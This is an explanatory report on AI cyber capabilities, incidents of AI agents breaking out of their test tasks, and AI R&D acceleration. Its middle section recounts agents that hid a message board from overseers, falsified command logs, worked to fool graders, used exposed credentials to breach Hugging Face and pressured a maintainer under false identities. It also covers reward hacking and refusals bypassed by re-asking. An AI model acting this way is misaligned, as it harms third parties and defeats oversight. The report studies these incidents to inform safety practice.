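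The test was harder than a real attack in some ways, because the models had no internet access and the company had no employees to trick or forgotten old servers to exploit. Most organisations also use cloud services for logins and security, which could help or hinder an attacker. AISI considers its results a minimum, because better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could each improve them. Zero Energy did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, as an uplift trial would.

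Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British organisations by themselves. This seems fair, because many real networks are weaker than Zero Energy and some are unmonitored, though an attacker would still need an unrestricted model and a way in.

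### Why AISI's forecasts fell short

AISI also estimates how quickly models are improving at cyber tasks. Like METR, it measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to complete it. An earlier estimate was that the length of the tasks models could complete doubled every eight months. By 15 April, when ministers wrote to British businesses about the threat, the estimate was four months, according to Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks* (2026). At that rate, the length grows eightfold in a year, compared with about 2.8-fold under the earlier estimate.

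Even the faster estimate understated the pace of progress. AISI said that progress in 2026 was faster than it had forecast, even though it had repeatedly raised its forecasts during the year, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. A doubling time is calculated from existing models, so one unusually strong release can make it outdated. AISI counts the improvements in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest it has seen since it began testing.

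Zero Energy also requires an agent to discover its own route, an ability that a trend in task length may not capture. GPT-6 Astra came out about five months after Mythos Preview. With a four-month doubling time, models should by then have managed tasks about 2.4 times as long. But Zero Energy differs from The Last Ones in more than length, and a model that can't find a route will fail however long it keeps going.

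There are two reasons to be cautious about replacing the old rate with a faster one. The five months AISI spent on Zero Energy went into building the network, and an expert might break into it much faster. AISI's prediction was also about the range as designed, but the router mistake let the models skip part of it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected the range to "hold for a lot longer", and he may have been partly right about the intended version.

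### What is known about real attacks

People were using AI agents for espionage well before either Astra model existed. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic said with high confidence that the group worked for the Chinese state. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

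The attackers had told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing. Claude sometimes reported login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Both the attribution and the percentage depend on Anthropic's own investigation, because its evidence comes largely from customer accounts that outsiders can't inspect.

In August 2026, CISA and the FBI warned of an AI-backed campaign against Siemens S7 devices, which control industrial machinery. Jones (2026) reported in *AI-backed campaign targeting vulnerable Siemens S7 devices, CISA and FBI warn* that the hackers were disguising their scripts as legitimate software and targeting several industries, including energy and water. Google has disrupted what Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* describes as the first campaign to use a zero-day exploit developed by AI.

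The NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. The attackers connected AI models to ordinary hacking tools so that the models could plan a step, examine the result and adjust the next attempt. Some of these attacks interrupted services or gave the attackers a foothold. AI changed the speed, persistence and cost of the attacks, but the NCSC found that they used old weaknesses and did nothing an ordinary attacker couldn't already do, according to International Business Times UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*.

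This finding fits poorly with the original research that AISI saw on Zero Energy. The most likely explanation is that most attackers don't have an unrestricted Astra and don't need one while so many easy targets remain. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that AI had not invented new ways to attack. He expected it to help attackers find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a far greater scale, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. The Zero Energy results came out four weeks later and suggest that AI may soon invent new ways to attack.

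The attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and pensions to millions of people, shows how little officials may know at first. The DWP detected an incident on the night of Thursday 26 November and took some services offline. *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack* (Pylas, 2026) reported that by Saturday the department had confirmed a deliberate attempt to gain unauthorised access. It had no evidence that the attackers had obtained personal data, and payments continued as normal.

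Two days later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, and he argued for human control of AI. The government has not named the attackers, the tools or the methods, and investigators have not published final forensic findings. The attack is therefore confirmed, but officials only suspect that AI played a part. Engadget went further and called it "an AI-powered hack", in a passage about whether people might suspect rogue AI of causing a series of recent outages.

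That suspicion is understandable, since AI companies' own agents had broken into outside systems earlier in the year, but outages have many causes. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, told the Senate that an improperly configured router caused a nationwide halt to US air traffic that left passengers sleeping in airports, according to MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act*.

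### How soon open-weight models could catch up

AISI estimated how far open-weight models trail by comparing two leading ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models. It used the longer ranges and 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each task.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimated the lag behind closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

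On The Last Ones, one of AISI's ranges, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even then. V4-Pro's lag on long attacks is therefore probably more than seven months. AISI has fewer ranges than short tasks, so it considers the range comparison weaker evidence. It also warns that neither result shows whether open-weight models will soon repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

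If the lag stayed the same, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, between January and April 2027. Diario TI reports that Haigh expects open-weight models with comparable abilities during 2027. These models may also be cheap to run. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro made much less progress.

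Users can often remove an open-weight model's trained refusals, but in AISI's tests the refusals were barely an obstacle even when left intact. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers got past these refusals by asking again.

### Building resilience

The NCSC's main response is to make organisations harder to break into and quicker to recover. This works the same way whether the attacker has a stolen Astra account, a downloaded model or no AI at all, so it doesn't depend on controlling access to models. Haigh said none of the advice was new, but that it had become more urgent.

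The NCSC tells organisations to treat any cyber-risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date. A company may have left an old flaw unrepaired because it expected no skilled attacker to bother with it, but cheap AI agents make leaving it unrepaired riskier.

The next step is to remove internet access from systems that don't need it, so that attackers can't reach them directly. For systems that must stay online, the NCSC recommends continuous monitoring and installing security updates within hours rather than days. Organisations should replace or disconnect exposed legacy systems that they can't update or monitor, and assume that attackers may already have broken into them.

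These steps address the ways most attacks begin. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents started through a flaw in a public-facing application, a deceptive message, a misused account or a remote-access service, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The figures cover the year to August 2026, before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported from September. The pattern could change if attackers gain models that find new ways in.

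Prevention will sometimes fail, as it did on Zero Energy, which had several of the protections that experts recommend. The NCSC therefore also advises organisations to protect administrator accounts, test their backups and rehearse their response to an attack. Haigh expects attacks by current models to be detectable, but this helps only if defenders react in time. A company whose security staff work from 9am to 6pm leaves its network unwatched for 15 hours overnight, about as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run.

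Many organisations will find the advice hard to follow. An urgent update can break the software it is meant to protect, so installing one within hours requires staff who can test it quickly and undo it if it fails. Hospitals and factories may depend on equipment too old to update and too expensive to replace soon. Moira Bergin, a Democratic staff director in the US House of Representatives, told a panel in December that politicians get little visible credit for spending on security.

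In two British pilot schemes, officials used frontier models to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The repairs are useful, but it is hard to tell how much safer the systems are now without knowing how many serious flaws remain.

The DWP was resilient enough to keep paying benefits and pensions while its online services were down during the attack. But in ITPro's *DWP cyber attack*, Trevor Dearing of the security company Illumio argues that such shutdowns are often a "symptom of limited containment". Public-sector networks are large, interconnected and full of old systems, and when staff can't tell how far an attacker has moved, they have to switch everything off. Strict barriers between the parts of a network would let them disconnect only the affected part.

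## Agents that broke out of their assigned tasks

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a hacking test, and their instructions covered only the programs in the test.

Most of what outsiders know about the incident comes from two reports published on 26 August: a technical account by OpenAI and an independent study by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The study, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), drew on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and a copy of their messages. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their text. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they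 relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse it. They warn that Sol may have made mistakes or described the agents' conduct too charitably.

### The test and the message board

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a particular vulnerability. The agent has to exploit that vulnerability to obtain a flag, a secret piece of text that proves the exploit worked. The instructions forbid any other method. OpenAI ran each agent in a separate sandbox without direct internet access, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

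ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the benchmark's tasks have no solution that follows the instructions. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. All of them could install software from the same internal package service. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed other agents using the service and created a folder there whose name was a request for help. Others found the folder and replied in the same way. One wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". More than 50 agents were posting within a few hours, and by 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

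Within hours, the agents worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so any of them could have submitted a correct one. But they had read the paper about the benchmark and inferred that a grader would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They spent the next few days trying to fool such a grader, but OpenAI was not using one. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting their flags.

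The agents organised this work fairly well. One agent with a large computing budget gave out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of them on. Agents adopted words such as "hold" and "veto" to avoid interfering with each other. Some pressed agents with little budget left to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks. Agents also developed ways to falsify the record of the commands they had run. About 7% of the transcripts contain falsified entries, and as far as the investigators could tell, these were all small tests.

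### The attack on Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them to the message board. Early the next morning the same agent got a Hugging Face server to return internal data, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon one of them ran its own commands on the company's servers. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one place to administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, and copied four private code repositories and some private data.

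About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that were active on the message board as the attack grew on 11 July.

The investigators think the agents' main motive was to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked. The agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how to trick it. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' search for solutions to the tasks. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol sort the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It judged that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions for about 30%. These percentages are rough because the investigators had no time to check the sorting carefully. The investigators' explanation is still more convincing, since the agents could already generate the flags and many had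 concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

The agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. When one agent asked permission to email a dataset's owner, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). Such restraint rarely limited what the agents did. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did.

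### How OpenAI found out

Most of the attack was over before OpenAI knew about it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think an outside process killed them for an unrelated reason. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. It disclosed the attack three days later without knowing who was responsible, and said it had told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was safe.

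On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about a separate intrusion into its research systems. Agents running on a different internal model had found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. On 20 July, staff investigating the intrusion found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI shut down ExploitGym and the message board that day, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and made the incident public on 21 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

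OpenAI could have acted much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. On 8 May an agent in training couldn't open the files it needed for a spreadsheet task and tried to reach the internet through the package service. Four days later another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden access.

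A security alert on 27 June led OpenAI's responders to ExploitGym agents probing the internal network, but the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents overloaded the package service and it failed. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the route the agents had used, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The managers running incident response still did not understand how much the agents had been communicating.

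### Why training can produce this behaviour

OpenAI attributes the agents' conduct partly to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Reinforcement learning strengthens this behavior whenever cheating scores as well as an honest solution. If a task is impossible, every honest attempt fails, and a model can get a high score only by cheating.

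OpenAI found examples in the training of the models involved. It asked one agent to recreate a piece of software and let it compare its output with that of a hidden original. The agent gained access to the original and submitted an exact copy. Another agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the page had no such setting, so the agent took full control of the machine and changed the time. Both attempts scored well. OpenAI found that cheating became more common during the training runs behind the incident, and that in one run agents also probed systems outside their tasks more often.

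In July, the agents were probably applying habits from earlier training, since ExploitGym was an evaluation and its scores were not being used to train them. A model that has often succeeded by getting around broken tools may treat another company's security as another obstacle to get around. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", which recalls stories of genies granting wishes in ways the wisher never wanted.

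Persistence makes the problem worse because an agent that keeps working eventually runs out of permitted approaches. In OpenAI's data, agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board. But persistence also makes an agent useful on tasks that take days, so a developer can't simply remove it in training.

Coordination adds to the danger because agents can share whatever any one of them discovers. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way into a system. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%, and the others can then learn the route from a message board. Agents running on the same model probably share blind spots, which would lower the figure. But they can also combine partial results, and Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several goals that no single agent of similar ability could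 have reached.

OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool. It believes this training carried over to improvised channels, which agents also used on rare occasions during training. Some agents gave up their own chance of a good score to help the others, which simple score-seeking doesn't explain well. The agents may have learned to treat requests from other agents as instructions, but the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

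### Other break-ins

Anthropic disclosed similar cases on 30 July. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations. Mythos 5 had also published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems. AISI found that agents in its own tests had also targeted people outside the test.

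| Developer or tester | Date | What the agents reached | Stated cause | Delay before disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April 2026 | Three organisations | Misconfigured tests | At least three months for the earliest |
| OpenAI | 26 May | Hugging Face user accounts, with exposed credentials | Search for a particular file | Three months, counting to the August report |
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | Hugging Face's internal systems | Impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents | Ten days from the break-in, one day after OpenAI found the link |
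| AISI | 25–28 July | GitHub and the people who maintain a project there | Hard or misconfigured tasks, open internet access and missing instructions | One week |

OpenAI took a week to connect its agents with the July break-in and went public a day later, so the time between discovery and disclosure may greatly understate the full delay. The list is also incomplete. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular, the security testing firm, found another case involving an OpenAI model.

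### AISI's tests and OpenAI's claim about Astra

AISI's July incident happened while it was comparing two cyber ranges. It ran seven models on them, 122 times in total, with the models' hacking filters off and internet access on so that agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

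Most of the actions came from one agent's long attempt to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When the agent needed approval, it created false identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. An agent also left messages offering to cooperate with others on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI noticed on 28 July, when its security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. It has found no resulting harm.

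The setup contributed to the agents' conduct. The prompt named some systems as out of bounds but, as OpenAI points out, didn't tell agents how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But AISI saw the same conduct in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly. AISI isn't sure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

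On 28 September AISI published a fully simulated test for unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that others will install. AISI (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra carried out these attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A pre-release version of Astra, with its hacking filters off, completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

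These results seem to contradict OpenAI's claim at Astra's release that the model was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI's evidence included a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In one flagged case, Astra extracted a login credential and used it to read Slack messages.

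Both results can be correct. Ordinary coding tasks rarely give an agent a reason to attack anyone, so Astra can behave better on them and still behave worse in a difficult hacking test. Greater skill could also account for part of the gap, because the rate of completed attacks is the chance that a model tries multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. As a hypothetical example, if Sol had tried in 30% of runs and succeeded in 21% of those attempts, it would also have scored 6.3%. But AISI describes more frequent attack activity, which suggests that skill isn't the whole explanation.

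OpenAI's evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the one it made. Astra probably causes fewer problems in everyday programming, although its rate of serious flags there is still about 630 per million tasks. Socket also notes that Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol did. AISI's result matters more for approved security specialists who use Astra without its usual filters. OpenAI acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested limits what its alignment evaluations can show. It later shelved a planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

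### Misconfigured tests or an early loss of control

OpenAI describes the July incident as an outlier that required several unusual conditions at once. The tasks were impossible, the agents could work for days, and messages from other agents drew them away from their goal. The agents also lacked protections that customers' agents have. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's standard instructions and software for its coding product cut the tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

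The agents seriously damaged Hugging Face's security without malice, so its absence is only partly reassuring. In May, an agent doing an ordinary spreadsheet task responded to a missing file by trying to break through a network barrier, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a freak accident in a hacking test. Misconfigurations may explain when agents misbehave, but the reason they respond to obstacles this way has to lie in their training. Developers will also never remove every broken tool or impossible request from the real world.

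Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned of an AI botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, takes the more moderate view that the incidents are an "early warning". The July agents built one part of a botnet, a tool for sending instructions to many hijacked servers at once. But the model was running on OpenAI's computers, so the agents stopped when their processes there stopped. They also showed little sign of trying to hide from people, as most of their deception was aimed at the automated scorer.

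Hassabis's description fits this evidence better. OpenAI did lose control for several days, in that its agents were attacking another company and nobody at OpenAI knew, but it could still regain control once it found out. A botnet that survived its developer's intervention would need agents that could keep a model running on machines the developer couldn't reach, and the July attack does not show that agents can do this.

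### What the proposed responses would have changed

Stronger isolation would have made the biggest difference. OpenAI has removed the shared package service from its research environment and now requires risky code to run in tighter sandboxes behind two independent layers of network controls. In July the agents used that service to communicate and to reach the internet, so removing it would probably have prevented the attack. Repairing it was not enough, because after OpenAI closed one route on 5 and 6 July, the agents reached the internet by another within two days.

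Narrower permissions could have helped more at Hugging Face than at OpenAI, which had already withdrawn the login its agents shared. The agents' first successful attack required them to publish material on Hugging Face's site, and the exposed credentials let them do so. Read-only credentials, or ones that expired quickly, would have made this step harder.

OpenAI now uses AI models to monitor the reasoning and actions of agents with access to tools. It says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI built the system knowing what to look for. An alert also doesn't help if the people who receive it let the test continue, as they did on 27 June. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rule may matter more than the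 monitor, since staff following it in June could have stopped the agents two weeks before the break-in. AISI is adding live monitoring to its own tests for the same reason.

Faster incident reporting would have had to start inside OpenAI, where one team saw the message board in May but the managers in charge of incidents did not grasp its importance in July. A prompt warning to Hugging Face about the May activity might have led it to look for exposed credentials. The Decoder reports that METR also wants independent researchers to trace serious misbehaviour to its causes in training, and accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Investigating the May incidents this way might have uncovered the training habits that reappeared in July, but only if OpenAI had recognised that the incidents were serious enough to investigate.

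Liability would make a developer pay for the damage its agents cause. It might have changed the decision in June to let the test go on, because OpenAI would have had to weigh possible damage to others against a few days' delay. It could not have stopped the attack once it was under way. But a company facing large claims has a reason to disclose as little as possible. A law could reduce this problem by making reporting compulsory and penalising concealment more heavily than the incident itself.

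OpenAI has also proposed safety cases before large training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the research model, OpenAI would have had to show that agents in training could not reach the internet or each other, and the events of May would have disproved both claims. That might have halted the run before the habits grew stronger. But the agents attacked Hugging Face during the July evaluation, which a rule covering only large training runs would have allowed. To cover that evaluation, OpenAI would need a safety case for any work that gives a capable model tools and several days to use them.

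## How much AI is speeding up AI research

OpenAI did not intend to release the model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face. AI companies keep such internal models and use some of them to help build the next ones. If this speeds up research, dangerous capabilities will arrive sooner, and software makers and governments will have less time to prepare. Faster research might also produce models that speed up research further, as Christiano fears.

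Outsiders can't easily measure the pace of AI research, because most of it happens inside companies on models nobody else can test. The best evidence comes from METR, which got unusually deep access to Anthropic's internal data. In November 2026 it reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

### METR's study of Anthropic

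From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much AI had contributed, and whether any bottleneck would stop the pace from rising further. It published the study on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the information it had access to. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute (the computing power used to train a model), headcounts, staff surveys, counts of merged code, and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff on a wide range of topics, excluding the most sensitive. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive to share.

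The data covered three recent models that the public has never used, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training them between July and October.

### The benchmark index

Anthropic tracks its progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for general ability devised by the research group Epoch AI. The index uses item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model gets an ability score C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and a computer finds the values that best fit all the known results. In its usual form the method assumes that

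expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model doesn't have to take every test. If some models have taken both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one, their results link the two, so the index can keep rising after models have mastered any single test.

Anthropic's version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. To detect a change of pace, Anthropic fits a two-piece line to the scores over time and compares the slopes.

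METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The index could exaggerate the change. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration may apply only to "well-specified tasks", which a program or a language model can grade, and not to "messy" ones that are harder to define. This limitation is serious because a model can improve quickly on tasks with a clear score without getting much better at choosing what to research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan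 al doble de velocidad que antes* (2026), METR also thinks progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive.

The result also depends on the unreleased models. Anthropic's documentation for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out the view that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. He writes that someone could argue this from the public models alone.

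### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was already using more compute with each generation before October 2025, so continued growth at the same rate would not explain why progress sped up.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (1.9^0.8), and all other causes together by about 1.14. METR is very uncertain about the 80% figure. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

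The acceleration is better established than its cause. METR couldn't compare Anthropic with an identical company that worked without AI, so it inferred AI's contribution from interviews, surveys and internal records. New training methods can also speed up progress. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. According to Mowshowitz, though, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR is therefore less likely to have read its own expectations into ambiguous data.

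Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. It saw no strong evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would be a bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study and is not confident in this finding.

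### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the version METR published. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, and could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether important findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

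Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish added that the material was commercially sensitive, and that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

His argument is reasonable for the causes of the acceleration, since a detailed account of how AI improves training would help a competitor do the same. But withholding details leaves the public unable to check the most important findings. Outsiders can't reproduce the 1.9 figure without Anthropic's internal benchmarks. The 80% figure is even harder to check, because it rests on METR's reading of evidence that METR says often had "multiple plausible interpretations". METR's staff also disagreed with each other on some points.

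The conclusions could be right despite the redactions, and McCandlish, of Anthropic, says many of the conclusions match his own. But his agreement is not an independent check, because Anthropic supplied the data. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence strengthens the case. That may be true, but readers can't check it without seeing the evidence.

### OpenAI's smaller increase

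On 18 November, the day it released GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI published its own study, *Research acceleration*. On the study's internal version of Epoch's index, the frontier models that OpenAI tracks have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher than Epoch's, a much smaller increase than the near-doubling at Anthropic.

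The two comparisons differ in several ways:

| | METR on Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Index | Anthropic's version, with mostly internal benchmarks | OpenAI's internal version |
| Recent period | Since October 2025 | Since August 2025 |
| Earlier rate | Anthropic's own, before October 2025 | Epoch's, for the best models from all developers since late 2024 |
| Recent rate divided by earlier rate | 1.9 | About 1.17 |

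The choice of earlier period probably explains part of the gap. Epoch AI puts progress at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, but at only 6 points a year for models without reasoning. OpenAI's comparison therefore uses the faster rate as its baseline, while METR's earlier period begins in March 2024 and includes about six months before reasoning models existed. If the best models gained 6 points a year for those six months and 14 points a year for the next 13 months, the average would be about 11.5, and OpenAI's 16.4 would be 1.4 times as fast. This is only a rough illustration, since Anthropic uses a different scale.

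OpenAI also compares its results with the whole industry, whereas METR compared Anthropic with its own past. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the industry for a while just by catching up. Anthropic's internal benchmarks might also favour the skills it has worked hardest on.

Some of the difference may be real. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement-learning work after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's researchers also adopted agents on a large scale only recently. In October, each researcher's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, 11 times as much as in May. Any benefit would barely affect an average that starts in August 2025.

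The OpenAI result is a good reason not to apply the 1.9 figure to the whole industry, though it doesn't refute METR's result. Epoch's public index has also risen in a straight line since September 2024, so any acceleration since then is either limited to some companies or present only in unreleased models.

### What AI agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI estimates that in October, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

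Agents do much better at some jobs than at others. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but on 35% of those that involved launching one. According to iXBT, they succeeded on 29% of tasks that involved building environments in which to train and test models. Their lowest success rate, 25%, was for writing the code that runs finished models for users. These jobs are part of the same research process, so slow work on one can hold up the rest.

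OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, which could bias the trend in either direction. If they learned which tasks agents handle well and stopped assigning the others, the success rate would rise even if the model stayed the same. If they started assigning harder tasks, the success rate would understate the improvement.

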